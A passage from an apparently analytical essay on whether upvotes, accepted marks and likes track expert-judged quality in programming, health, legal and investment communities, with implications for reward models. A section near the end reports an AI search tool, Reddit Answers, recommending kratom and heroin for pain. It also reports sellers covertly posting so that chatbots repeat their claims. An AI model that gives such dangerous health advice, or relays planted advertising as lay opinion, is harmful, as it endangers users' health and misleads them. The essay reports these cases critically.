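Only the random numbers category shows a significant difference. It contains about 30 answers, and with five categories there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.04 by luck. Voters may really prefer the insecure method in this category, but showing that would take a larger sample.

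Votes were thus uninformative about security overall, rather than reversed. A reward model trained on them would learn nothing about security, whereas reversed votes would teach it to favour insecure code. It would still learn to favour whatever else wins votes, so if short code wins votes and the secure version is longer, the model could prefer insecure code in some cases.

In Fischer and colleagues' earlier study, insecure answers had lower average scores than secure ones, whereas in the 2019 study they had higher ones. The earlier sample was narrower, as it included only snippets that matched code in Android apps. But because the direction of the difference changed between samples, neither result is a good reason to think that voters consistently favour secure or insecure answers.

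The accepted mark was no better at identifying secure answers. Askers had accepted 297 of the secure answers (38%) and 239 of the insecure ones (37%). Someone who chose only accepted answers would have got insecure code 45% of the time, the same as by choosing at random.

Some of these votes may have matched expert advice when they were cast. Chen and colleagues applied one set of rules to ten years of answers, and experts' advice changed during that time. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used the hash function MD5 and four used an early version of TLS, whose weaknesses became widely known only later. Changing advice is a weaker excuse for later votes, since answers recommending MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after the Flame malware exploited its weakness. It doesn't excuse votes for empty certificate checks, which never protected anyone.

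### Reputation and trusted users

A Stack Overflow user's reputation seems to be little help to voters who can't recognise secure code themselves. Users earn reputation points mainly from upvotes on their posts, and the site calls those with at least 20,000 points "trusted users". Users who posted secure answers had a higher mean reputation than those who posted insecure ones (18,654 against 14,678). The difference was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues classed its size as negligible.

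The paper gives two different counts of insecure answers from trusted users and doesn't explain the difference: 26 of 72 (36%) in the introduction and 71 of 208 (34%) in the results section. Both rates are well below the 45% for all answers, although the paper presents them as evidence that reputation doesn't help. If the larger count is right, 47% of other users' answers were insecure, and the 13-point gap is probably too large to be chance. With the smaller count, the gap could easily be chance. Reputation may therefore help a little, but a reader who relied on it would still get insecure code about a third of the time.

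One reason is that people can earn points for knowledge of subjects other than security. The study describes an Android expert with 17,700 points who posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without knowing that they were unsafe. Another user, with 27,700 points, posted two almost identical pieces of encryption code, one using a secure mode of the AES cipher and the other an insecure mode, because two askers had requested different modes. The user didn't mention the insecure mode's weakness.

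### Repeating the studies on newer data

Most of these audits rest on a single copy of a site that users keep editing. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) tested how much this matters by repeating six security studies on newer data, and four gave significantly different results. Chen and colleagues' study was not among the six, but several of them are relevant to its conclusions.

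One study compared accepted answers with others, using a tool called DICOS to search C, C++ and Android posts for insecure code. DICOS checks how an answer changed between its first and latest versions, and flags it if the edits affected at least two of three things: security-sensitive functions, the order in which the code runs, and security words in the surrounding text.

| | Original study | Repeat on newer data |
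|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers flagged as insecure | 1.67% | 7.72% |
| Other answers flagged as insecure | 1.99% | 6.61% |
| Precision (share of flagged answers that were insecure) | 91% | 11% |

The apparent rise of about fourfold in the insecure share is hard to believe, because nearly nine out of ten of the flagged answers that Jallow and Bugiel checked by hand were false alarms (last row). They also report that the tool flagged 2.9% of all the posts they tested. That can't be the average of 7.72% and 6.61%, so those two shares must have a different base from the 2.9%.

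Jallow and Bugiel attribute the fall in precision to changes to the site's code. That may be part of the explanation, but when they ran the published software on the original team's data, it flagged 26,550 posts instead of 12,458, so their software may not have matched the version used for the published results. The tool can flag only answers that someone has edited, and accepted answers may get more edits, as Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues found for obsolete answers. The slightly higher figure for accepted answers therefore doesn't show that they are less secure.

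The figures for Python moved in the other direction. In the original study, 9.8% of accepted answers contained at least one insecure snippet, and in the repeat only 2.2% did. Jallow and Bugiel could reproduce the original Python numbers on the old data, so the software is less likely to explain the change. But fewer than half as many snippets met the study's selection criteria the second time, and the answers may have differed in other ways too. In both versions, users who wrote insecure Python answers had about the same reputation as other authors.

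The two studies whose findings held up were both about Java security code, the subject of Chen and colleagues' work. In the extended version of *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025), Jallow and Bugiel traced 2,370 snippets from the 2017 Android study, 687 of which had been labelled insecure. Over seven years, edits fixed nine of those 687. Jallow and Bugiel couldn't classify newer code because the original classifier was no longer available, so the share of new answers that are insecure may have changed.

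Warnings rarely lead to repairs elsewhere on the site either. Jallow and Bugiel counted about 3.1 million posts with a comment that seemed to concern security, and only 3% of those posts also had an edit that seemed to concern security. Their method relies on keywords and probably counts many irrelevant comments, so the true rate of repair could be higher. Even so, a useful warning may often appear only in the comments, where readers can find it but a dataset of answers and scores omits it.

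The percentages of insecure answers are therefore poor guides to Stack Overflow today. The finding that approval has no clear link to security has held up better. In Java, in C and C++, and in the original Android data, accepted answers were about as likely as others to be insecure or flagged as insecure. There is less evidence about vote scores, and most of it comes from Chen and colleagues' Java answers.

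These audits also compare answers to different questions, so votes might still favour the secure answer within a thread, for instance where a commenter has explained the danger. Testing this would require pairs of answers to the same question, one secure and one insecure, that both solve the asker's problem. The test would also need to account for timing, because secure answers are sometimes posted later as corrections. In one thread about encrypting text in Java, the asker accepted an answer that used DES in 2011, and the secure alternative didn't appear until 2013.

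## Votes and accuracy on health forums

Doctors who have audited health forums have mostly found the advice reasonable on average, but few tested whether better answers got more votes. Readers of these forums also have less evidence for judging answers than programmers do, because someone with a rash can see whether it fades but usually can't tell whether the diagnosis was right.

Two audits are fairly reassuring about the accuracy of online health discussions. Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, asked doctors and lay people to rate threads from Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (2006), in *Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list*, searched for false statements and checked whether anyone corrected them.

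Other results are more mixed. *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* compared replies on two parenting sites with medical reference works. *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) graded diagnoses of skin complaints on Reddit. Ameri and colleagues looked for features of question-and-answer sites associated with better health advice.

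| Audit | What the researchers judged | Main result | What it can show about votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | 25 whole threads | 81% of assessments in the better half of the scale | Nothing, as raters judged threads rather than replies |
| Esquivel and colleagues | 4,600 emails to a list | 10 false or misleading, 7 of them corrected | Nothing, as the list had no votes |
| *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* | Replies on two parenting sites | 55% to 90% agreed with the evidence, depending on the topic | Nothing, as it measured average accuracy |
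| Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues | The top-voted diagnosis on each of 300 posts | Mean accuracy 3.28 out of 5 | Little, as they graded no lower-voted comments |
| Ameri and colleagues | 900 questions and answers from nine sites | Voting features did not predict quality | Whether sites with votes do better, but not whether higher-voted answers do |

### Ratings of whole threads

Cole and colleagues chose threads in which they thought the asker could, and probably should, have consulted a doctor. Eight doctors and nine lay people took part, and the doctors completed 58 of the 79 assessments. The raters scored each thread from 1 (best) to 5 on accuracy, completeness, how sensible the replies were, whether a reader would act appropriately and how useful the asker would find it. Totals could range from 5 (best) to 25. Of the 78 complete assessments, 25 totalled 10 or less and only three totalled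 more than 20. In 11 of the 79 assessments (14%), raters called the information somewhat or very inaccurate, and in 18 (23%) they said it left out most or all of what they expected.

Doctors and lay people complained of inaccuracy equally often, but not always about the same threads. Four doctors and three parents rated two Reddit threads about chickenpox. In one, a parent posted a photo of a child's spots and asked what they were, and in the other, parents discussed the vaccine. All four doctors rated the vaccine thread better, with an average total of 9.8 against 18 for the spots thread (lower is better). The parents' averages were almost equal, at 12.7 for the vaccine thread and 12.3 for the spots thread. One parent preferred the spots thread, one preferred the vaccine thread, and one gave them the same score. Seven raters and two threads on different questions are very weak evidence,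 but these parents' ratings would not have helped identify the thread the doctors preferred.

Doctors also disagreed with one another. In a thread where a mother asked whether five months was too young to expose a baby to chickenpox on purpose, one doctor's ratings totaled 10 and another's totaled 23.

Because the raters judged whole threads, a bad reply followed by a good correction could still earn a decent score. In the thread about the baby, some parents saw little harm in the idea, but several others told the mother not to do it. She concluded that the ideal age to catch chickenpox was two to six years. In the thread about the spots, which received the worst ratings, some replies urged the parent to see a doctor, and the parent later reported doing so. An asker who reads every reply may therefore do better than the average reply would suggest. Rating whole threads also makes it impossible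 to tell whether readers had voted for the better replies.

Accuracy also varied by topic. On the parenting sites, 90% of replies about colds agreed with the medical evidence and 5% disagreed. For bowel problems, the figures were 66% and 16%. For rashes, 55% of the advice agreed with the evidence and none disagreed. Much of the rash advice recommended natural remedies for which the researchers found no evidence either way, so the other 45% should not be counted as errors.

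Studies that assess harm instead of accuracy have also reached different conclusions. *Empowerment of patients in online discussions about medicine use* classed most forum posts as harmless, including one that advised throwing away insulin that might have become too warm, which is safe but could waste good insulin. *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* found a substantial amount of potentially harmful advice and warned that ignoring alarm symptoms may delay the diagnosis of a life-threatening disease.

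### Corrections from other users

Esquivel and colleagues studied an unmoderated mailing list with about 500 members. A general practitioner read every message from 1 January to 23 April 2005 and picked out 32 doubtful statements. Two more doctors, one of them a breast cancer surgeon, checked these against the medical literature, and the three agreed that ten were false or misleading. Other members corrected seven of the ten, on average after four and a half hours and two further messages.

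Ten errors in 4,600 messages is a rate of 0.22%, which probably makes the list look more accurate than it was. Many messages presumably made no medical claim. The doctors also ignored anything phrased as a question or an opinion, so "I believe ice is best for a burn" would not have counted as an error. Nobody else checked for mistakes that the first doctor missed. The paper cites an earlier study that found about 6% of posts on an epilepsy forum were objectively inaccurate.

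Members corrected seven of the ten errors, but with so few errors the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. One member made three of the seven corrections, all about the expiry of drugs. Three of the six people who corrected others had posted false or misleading statements themselves, so readers could not have identified the reliable members by noting who corrected people. Most of the errors were unlikely to hurt anyone, so the study is weak evidence that members would catch a dangerous one.

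Dhatariya (2006), in *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, objected that breast cancer is common and gets a lot of attention, and that people know far less about rarer conditions. Dhatariya, a hospital endocrinologist, was relying on personal experience, but the objection is plausible because a group can correct an error only if someone in it knows better. Mumsnet's head of policy claimed in Medical Xpress' *Research reveals advice given on internet health forums* (2016) that errors on the site rarely go unchallenged, but gave no figures.

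Corrections may also do little to improve a system that learns from votes, because they affect its preference labels only if they lead people to vote differently.

### What three dermatologists thought of Reddit's diagnoses

Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues took 150 posts from each of two Reddit forums, r/SkinCareAddiction and r/DermatologyQuestions. Each post had a photo and a request for a diagnosis. Three dermatologists graded the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis on each post, using scales from 1 to 5. The mean was 3.28 for accuracy and 3.30 for appropriateness, where 5 is best, and 2.33 for being misleading or potentially dangerous, where 5 is worst. In 93 of the 300 posts (31%), the comment named a diagnosis that none of the dermatologists gave.

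This looks like a high failure rate until one sees how often the dermatologists disagreed. All three gave the same diagnosis for only 157 posts (52.3%), although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The agreement ceiling for two dermatologists is somewhat higher than 52.3%, because two people agree more often than three. In each of the other 143 posts, at most one of the three possible pairs of dermatologists can have agreed. Average agreement between two of them was therefore at least 52.3% and at most

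$$52.3\% + \frac{47.7\%}{3} = 68.2\%$$

Even another dermatologist would probably have contradicted any one of these three on at least a third of the posts.

The Reddit comment matched at least one of the three dermatologists on 69% of posts and none of them on the other 31%. Each dermatologist matched at least one of the other two on between 52% and 84% of posts, on average. This comparison slightly favors Reddit, because a comment had three chances to match and a dermatologist had only two. The dermatologists could also see the comment while making their own diagnosis, which may have drawn some of them towards it. Still, the popular diagnosis may not have been much further from the dermatologists' diagnoses than those were from one another.

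The 31% mismatch rate is not an error rate, because the dermatologists didn't always agree with each other. A comment that contradicts a unanimous diagnosis from three dermatologists is probably wrong, but one that differs from a divided panel could easily be right. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues didn't report how many of the 93 mismatches were of each kind, so the rate among the 157 posts with a unanimous diagnosis could be anywhere from zero to 59%.

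Poor photos and short histories probably explain some of the disagreement. In an earlier study that the team cites, five dermatologists agreed on 79% of cases sent in by other clinicians, but in another such study three dermatologists agreed on only 44% to 70%. If a photo doesn't show enough for a diagnosis, readers can vote for the right one only by luck. The study's own dermatologists recommended seeing a dermatologist in 88.6% of their assessments, which suggests that "get this looked at" was often the best reply. The study excluded comments that gave no diagnosis, so it would have missed such a reply even if readers had voted it to the top.

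The team could have tested the votes by having the dermatologists grade one lower-voted diagnosis from each post as well, without seeing the scores.

### Who answers and how many people vote

The result of a vote depends on who answers and who votes. Zhao (2025), in *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*, examined 528,383 comments on the Reddit forum r/medical_advice but did not measure their accuracy. Users labelled as medical professionals wrote 55,296 of the comments, or about 10%. Zhao gives the share as 12%, apparently because the calculation left out comments by users with no label. Nurses wrote more than half of the professionals' comments. Physicians wrote about 2% of all comments.

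Reddit doesn't show who voted, so the number of professionals among the voters is unknown. Few people probably voted, since the average post had a score of 2 and about three comments. Zhao doesn't give scores for the comments, but if they were similar, one or two votes would often decide which reply scored highest. The jury theorem gives little reason to trust such a small group, even if its members judge fairly well.

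People nevertheless use these forums to check what their doctors told them. Schwartz (2019), in *How often do patients turn to social media for STD second opinions?*, summarises a research letter in the medical journal JAMA about r/STD, a forum on sexually transmitted diseases. Of 500 sampled posts, 58% asked for a diagnosis, and a fifth of those came from people whom a health professional had already diagnosed. Most requests got a reply, with a median wait of about three hours for the first. The researchers did not assess whether the diagnoses were accurate.

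Ameri and colleagues found that expertise predicted answer quality much better than voting did. They used a form of regression that drops any predictor that doesn't help, and it dropped voting, following, virtual points and reputation within the site. The best predictor of quality was whether experts wrote the answers, followed by whether the site paid for them. But the study covered only nine sites, and those with voting differed from the others in many ways, so the separate effect of voting is hard to estimate. The physicians also judged only one answer to each question, so the study couldn't test how well votes rank answers to the same question.

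### Likes and quality in health videos

Researchers have compared popularity with quality more directly in health videos. They usually measure quality with DISCERN, a questionnaire about the reliability of treatment information, or the Global Quality Scale (GQS), an overall rating from 1 to 5.

Studies differ on both the direction and the strength of the relation between likes and quality scores. *Quality and reliability assessment of systemic lupus erythematosus related health information* found that short videos with more likes had slightly lower DISCERN scores. *Evaluating TikTok and YouTube as patient-education resources on kidney transplantation* found no significant relation between likes and either of the two scales it used. *Realfood and Cancer*, a study of videos about diet, found a weak positive relation, and *YouTube as an information source in deep margin elevation*, about a dental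 procedure, found a stronger one.

| Subject of the videos | Correlation of likes with DISCERN | Correlation of likes with GQS |
|---|---|---|
| Lupus, short-video platforms | −0.23 (significant) | 0.02 |
| Kidney transplants, TikTok | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Kidney transplants, YouTube | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "Real food" and cancer, YouTube | 0.25 (significant) | Not significant |
| Deep margin elevation, YouTube | No significant relation reported | 0.43 (significant) |

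A correlation, *r*, can be turned into an approximate figure for pairwise agreement. If likes and quality were jointly normal, the video with more likes would also be the better one in a random pair with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 64% for the dental videos and 43% for the lupus videos on DISCERN, compared with 50% for guessing. Likes are far from normally distributed, so these figures are rough, but they show that even the best result in the table is a fairly weak signal.

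That best result may also reflect audience size more than approval. The dental videos with higher GQS scores had more likes, but they also had more dislikes, and the correlation with dislikes was slightly higher (0.47). Better videos seem to have reached more people and so received more of both. Likes per view are a better measure of approval. *Dissemination of Misinformative and Biased Information about Prostate Cancer on YouTube* found that videos of higher scientific quality got fewer likes per view (*p* = 0.015).

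Raw view totals can also mislead when one group has more videos than the other. *The Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Non-Sense*, a study of 100 psoriasis videos, reports that misleading videos had 3.6 times as many total views as useful ones, excluding two drug advertisements that had 80% of all views. But 63 of the videos were misleading and only 32 were useful. The misleading ones had about 1.8 times as many views per video, and a few very popular videos could account for that difference.

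DISCERN gives credit for naming sources, admitting uncertainty and describing risks, so a short video can be correct and still score badly. Longer videos scored higher on both quality scales in the lupus study and on YouTube in the kidney study. *Quality of Information in Gallstone Disease Videos on TikTok* found lower DISCERN scores among videos with more likes and concluded that viewers can't distinguish good videos from bad ones. Viewers may also just like short videos, which have less room for the details that raise a DISCERN score.

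*Quality and reliability of cancer- and tumor-related videos on YouTube*, a review of many such studies, describes a "quality–popularity paradox" in which professional videos get fewer views than misleading personal stories. In one study it cites, on nutrition for children with cancer, quality scores correlated negatively with daily views (−0.36 to −0.40). A larger review of 202 articles and 22,300 videos on health in general found no significant correlation between popularity and quality, according to *Quality, reliability and popularity assessment of Turkish YouTube videos on human papillomavirus*. Because individual results vary so much, an average correlation near zero, with exceptions in both directions, seems more likely than a general preference for bad information.

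Inaccurate cancer articles get somewhat more engagement on social media than accurate ones. In *Cancer Misinformation and Harmful Information on Facebook and Other Social Media* (2022), articles with misinformation had a median of 2,300 engagements, compared with 1,600 for factual ones (*p* = 0.05). The difference between harmful and safe articles was clearer, with medians of 2,300 and 1,500 (*p* = 0.007), but the ranges overlapped heavily. The middle half of the harmful articles had between 1,400 and 4,700 engagements, and the middle half of the safe ones had between 810 and 4,700. Engagement counts also normally include comments and shares, so people who shared an article to complain about it would have added to its total.

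None of this transfers directly to forums, because a viewer usually sees one video at a time, chosen by a recommendation system, while forum readers see competing answers to the same question and can read objections to them. Experiments in which lay people and doctors rate the same answers are closer to the comparison that a preference label records.

### AI summaries of forum posts

Some AI products have presented forum posts as health advice with much of this context removed. In October 2025, a health worker posted on r/FamilyMedicine and noticed a link under the post to Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* reports that the first post the tool cited urged people with chronic pain to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom, a plant extract. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that kratom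 can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. The tool also suggested heroin for pain. When the health worker asked about fever in newborns, it mixed potentially dangerous advice with accurate advice.

Moderators of health forums complained that they could neither turn off Reddit Answers, the site's AI tool, nor flag its bad answers. In response, Reddit stopped showing related answers from the tool beside posts on sensitive topics. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* notes that the company didn't specify the topics and seemed to have no plans to give moderators control over the tool.

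These reports don't give the vote scores of the posts that Reddit Answers used, so the episode isn't evidence that readers approved of heroin for pain. The failure may have come from how the tool selected and summarised posts. A joke, or a mistake that the next reply corrects, can look like sincere advice once software takes it out of the thread.

Companies also have a reason to plant advice where AI systems will find it. Moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum told 404 Media that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy had been posting there covertly in the hope that chatbots would repeat their claims (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). An AI summary that treats such posts as ordinary patients' experiences would present advertising as lay opinion.

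Google tried a similar idea with What People Suggest, an experimental search feature unveiled in March 2025 that used AI to organise what people with a health condition had written in online discussions. By March 2026, Google had confirmed that it had removed the feature. eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) implies in its headline that safety was the reason, but Google told the Guardian that it was simplifying the search page and that quality and safety had nothing to do with the removal. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said the feature had ended months earlier and cited a November 2025 post as the public notice, but that post doesn't mention What People Suggest.

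## Popular answers in legal and financial advice communities

There is very little evidence on whether votes on legal answers agree with lawyers' judgments, much less than for programming or health. Most researchers who use legal forums either describe what people ask there or assume that the popular answer is correct. Finance is easier to study because researchers can check a stock tip against later share prices.

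Some research assumes that lay preference matches legal opinion. *Evaluating AI for Law* (2024) used the top-voted answer to each of the 200 most popular questions on Law Stack Exchange as the "expert label", though for questions from Reddit's r/legaladvice, law students wrote new answers. *FALQU* (2023), a collection of Law Stack Exchange questions for testing search engines, treats the answer the asker chose as the one to find. Labels based on votes or askers' choices cannot be used to test whether lay preference matches legal opinion, because using them as the standard assumes that it does. Researchers at the University of Washington showed lawyers cases based on r/legaladvice posts, but asked them when an AI system should give advice, not whether the forum's replies were right.

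### Lawyers' assessments of forum answers

The closest thing to an audit is *Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information* (Kyi, Santos and colleagues, 2025), which covers questions about "legitimate interests", one of the six legal grounds on which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations collect personal data. A team member who specialises in EU data protection law graded 94 accepted answers from Law Stack Exchange against legislation, rulings and official guidelines. They judged 69 (73.4%) legally sound, 19 partly sound and six unsound. About six of the sound answers were incomplete.

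That is a respectable result, but most of the questions were simple, such as whether tracking IP addresses counts as processing personal data. There was only one grader, so the result can't be compared with how often graders agree with each other, which would set a ceiling. The team graded only accepted answers, so the result can't show that askers chose well. Many of the 94 were probably also the most popular answers, since *ColdRoute* (2018) found that about 70% of the best answers on the Stack Exchange sites it examined had the highest vote score.

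Most of the errors that Kyi and colleagues describe would let a business do what it already wanted to do. Some answers said that a company could rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising, which regulators have ruled out. One said that an email with an opt-out should be compliant, although consent requires a clear affirmative act. Others said that the IP address of an unregistered visitor isn't personal data. The asker has good reason to accept such answers, and the people whose data the business collects probably never see the thread. This fits only loosely with the prediction that lay preferences won't reflect harm to other people, because nobody checked whether askers accepted convenient mistakes more often than inconvenient ones.

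In *Crowdsourcing Justice* (2024, first released in 2023), Matthew Dylag, a law professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, examined Reddit conversations in which people sought information and advice about more ordinary legal problems. According to Daniele's *Pitfalls of crowdsourced legal services from social media platforms* (2023), the study covered nine forums discussing legal problems in Ontario, including employment, family and housing disputes. Dylag found the quality of the advice "overwhelmingly below" that of a licensed lawyer or paralegal. Threads mixed helpful and misleading comments, and readers had to tell them apart.

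Dylag concluded that both crowdsourced legal research and crowdsourced legal advice may be appropriate in some contexts, because most people can't afford professional help. Daniele adds that Dylag's endorsement depended on readers being critical and checking the sources they were given. This is easier with research than with advice. A tenant can check that a link leads to a government form, but will find it much harder to tell whether a stranger has applied the law correctly to their lease.

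Whether "below a lawyer" is a bad result depends on the alternative, which may be no advice at all for someone who can't afford a lawyer. The verdict is also about overall quality, so it doesn't show whether voters favoured the better comments in each thread.

Legal advice also includes practical judgments that lay people may make reasonably well. In *Using Social Media as a Tool to Inform Person-Centred Justice*, Dylag (2025) analysed 441 conversations from eleven Ontario forums to learn how people experience the law. Commenters told 78.7% of people with employment problems to speak to a lawyer, compared with 52.8% of those with family problems and 11.4% of those with housing problems. Dylag suggests that housing differs because Ontario has strong tenant protections and a tribunal to enforce them.

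In the employment threads, people often said a lawyer would cost more than the claim was worth. When one worker went unpaid for three days, a commenter thought looking for a new job was a better use of time than going to court over $300. A lawyer might well agree about court, but could also suggest a complaint to the province's Ministry of Labour, which takes on much of the cost of investigating. Commenters suggested such a complaint in 18.4% of the employment conversations.

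Avvo, a site where named lawyers answer the public's questions, could support a better test. *Expert Finding in Legal Community Question Answering* (2022) identified the site's experts partly by how many of their answers askers had accepted, which again uses lay approval as a measure of legal skill. Researchers could instead ask independent lawyers to grade the accepted answer and another answer to the same question, without telling them which one the asker had accepted. But because lawyers write every answer, the test would include few of the mistakes that lay people make.

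### Moderation and credentials on r/legaladvice

The best-known legal forum, r/legaladvice, relies on moderators as well as votes. By 2018, it had more than 460,000 subscribers and 21 moderators, according to Vice's *Inside the Reddit Forum Where Panicked People Ask Strangers For Legal Help* (2018). One moderator, an attorney, told Vice that the team was "about 60-40 in favor of attorneys". The non-attorneys included a police officer and a labour organiser. Moderators removed comments that were abusive or off topic, or that advised something illegal, but they couldn't check every comment for accuracy.

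The moderators also recognised some long-standing commenters as "quality contributors" for giving good answers, a status that doesn't require a law licence. All posts on the forum are anonymous, according to Vice, so readers can't easily confirm that someone who claims to be a lawyer is one. Another forum, r/Ask_Lawyers, lets only lawyers answer, according to *20 places on Reddit*, but that rule doesn't restrict who votes.

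Moderation makes a forum safer, but it also makes it harder to tell whether votes identify good answers. If moderators delete the worst replies, the average accuracy of the remaining ones rises even if readers vote at random. An audit that finds most of the surviving top answers correct might therefore be measuring the moderators' work rather than the voters' judgment.

Deborah Rhode, a professor of legal ethics at Stanford, told Vice that experience affects the quality of legal services much more than credentials do, and that studies find non-lawyer specialists do better than lawyers in countries where they may give legal advice. A housing activist may know more about evictions than a divorce lawyer. But Rhode was describing specialists who stay within a defined area of practice, whereas someone on Reddit can answer a question about eviction and then one about immigration. Voters would also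 have to recognise who has the relevant experience.

The lawyer Scott Greenfield found that a Reddit forum about police misconduct treated one lawyer as an authority even though that lawyer's opinions were mostly wrong and never entirely accurate, according to Above the Law. This is one critic's opinion of one commenter. If Greenfield was right, the example supports Rhode's point about licences but casts doubt on the crowd's ability to do without them.

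Daniele, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, objects that anonymous commenters face no consequences for bad advice. Licensed lawyers in Ontario carry insurance and answer to a regulator, so a client who loses money because of a lawyer's mistake has some way to recover it. This is a good reason to prefer a lawyer, but it doesn't affect whether a particular Reddit comment is correct.

Good outcomes get attention on the forum. In one of its most popular posts, a woman described how she sat on someone's laptop at a party and broke the screen. She offered to pay the full $2,200 cost, but the owner wanted the price of an upgraded model and took her to small claims court. Commenters told her she owed only the cost of repairs or the laptop's depreciated value. She fought the case and paid less than $300. A person who followed bad advice and lost would have less reason to post an update, and other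 users might be less inclined to upvote it.

### A popular rule that is wrong in one state

Readers have trouble judging legal answers because the right answer often depends on where the asker lives, when things happened and what the asker left out. In an invented example, a shop assistant in the United States writes that her manager dismissed her last week, after three years, without giving a reason. The most popular reply, with 240 upvotes, is sympathetic and clear. Its writer explains that American employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, apart from a few illegal ones such as race. Another commenter, whose reply gets six upvotes, says the answer depends on her state and asks where she lives.

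She lives in Montana. Since 1987, Montana has generally required employers to have good cause to dismiss anyone who has completed a probationary period. She may therefore have a claim for up to four years of lost wages. She normally has one year to sue, and she may first have to go through her employer's own complaints procedure. If a union contract covers her job, different rules apply.

The popular reply correctly states the usual rule in the other 49 states, so most readers who check it against what they know will find nothing wrong. About one American in 300 lives in Montana. If 100 randomly chosen Americans vote on the reply, the chance that none of them lives there is (299/300)¹⁰⁰, or about 72%, and a voter who does live there may not know the law. If the shop assistant believes the reply, she will look for another job and let the deadline pass. She will probably never learn that she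 had a claim, so she will have no reason to return and remove her accepted mark.

There is some anecdotal evidence of this kind of mistake. Comic Sands quotes an anonymous commenter, apparently a lawyer, who described a thread where everyone else's advice was correct in general but completely wrong for the person asking.

Counting wrong answers would understate how often the crowd disagrees with lawyers. If 300 people around the country asked the same question without naming their state, the at-will reply would be roughly right for 299 of them. In all 300 threads, a careful lawyer would still prefer the reply that asks for the state, because the lawyer can't tell which asker is the exception. The crowd's favourite reply could therefore be correct over 99% of the time while the crowd's pairwise agreement with lawyers was close to zero.

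### What lay readers can judge in a legal answer

Stanford Law School has published a list of criteria for legal answers, covering presentation, content, accuracy, sources, warnings and bias. The criteria aren't sorted by who can assess them, but many divide fairly naturally into those lay readers can judge and those that need a lawyer, as the dismissal example shows.

| Stanford's criteria | Who can judge them | The popular reply |
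|---|---|---|
| Plain language and empathy | Any reader | Good |
| Clear steps to take | Any reader | None |
| Specific to the asker's jurisdiction, cites the law, asks for missing facts | A lay reader who knows to look | Does none of these |
| Covers exceptions | Usually a lawyer | Omits Montana |
| States the law correctly | A lawyer | Wrong for this asker |
| States procedure correctly, including deadlines | A lawyer | Leaves out the one-year limit |

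Lay voters could probably improve most on the third row. They don't need legal training to notice that a reply never asks which state the person lives in. Stanford classes such omissions as matters of coverage and notes that a trained person or a machine could check for them without assessing accuracy. But a reply can cite a statute and misread it, so these checks would find careless answers more reliably than mistaken ones.

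Clarity and empathy also matter, because a frightened tenant gets little from a correct answer that they can't understand or find too cold to finish reading. But readers may treat these qualities as signs of accuracy. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal advice. Most didn't mention checking the advice, and the researchers argue that people relied on its lawyer-like form and reassuring tone. Some may have checked it without saying so. In a survey reported in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, people who had used a chatbot for a recent legal dispute drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, and only 6% had used the chatbot alone.

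Other users may not check the AI-generated legal advice that people post. Owens and colleagues found an average of 2.5 reactions per post in legal forums, compared with 38.4 in technology forums. People who posted the advice in legal forums, where lawyers were most likely to see it, therefore got few reactions. The larger audience in technology forums was presumably better at judging the software than the law.

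### Stock tips and follower counts

Outcomes can replace an expert panel in judging stock tips, because anyone can later compare a recommended share's return with the market's. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *Finfluencers*, a working paper about people who post investment advice on the social network StockTwits. They measured abnormal returns, the difference between actual returns and those expected given the market, and used a statistical model to separate skill from luck.

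They classed 28% of the influencers as skilled, with tips that earned an abnormal return of 2.6% a month. Another 16% had no skill either way. The remaining 56% were "antiskilled", which means that their tips lost money predictably, at 2.3% a month, and a follower would have done better by doing the opposite. If the unskilled group earned zero, the average across influencers was

$$0.28 \times 2.6\% + 0.56 \times (-2.3\%) \approx -0.6\% \text{ a month}$$

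The antiskilled influencers also had more followers than the skilled ones, and more influence on how ordinary investors traded. The average follower therefore probably did worse than this calculation suggests.

This result fits poorly with the idea that people vote well when they get quick feedback, since a bad tip can lose money within days. Part of the explanation is that the feedback is noisy, which makes a bad tip much harder to catch than a spreadsheet formula that gives the wrong total. Suppose the monthly abnormal return on a single tip has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After five independent tips from a typical antiskilled influencer, a follower would still have about a 30% chance of being ahead of the market. A follower of a typical skilled influencer would need about 60 tips for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero.

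Noise can explain why followers fail to find skilled influencers, but not why they favour antiskilled ones. Kakhbod and colleagues attribute this preference to homophily, the tendency to follow people who think as they do. Antiskilled influencers tended to recommend shares that had recently risen and that other users were already excited about. Many amateur investors like the same shares, so the advice confirms what they believe.

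Popularity may also cause some of the losses. If thousands of followers buy a share on the same tip, they can push its price too high, and it then falls back. Kakhbod and colleagues report that influencers' advice led to excessive trading and mispriced shares, and that betting against the advice earned 1.2% a month. A share price is a less independent standard than a compiler or a medical guideline, because the crowd being tested can move it.

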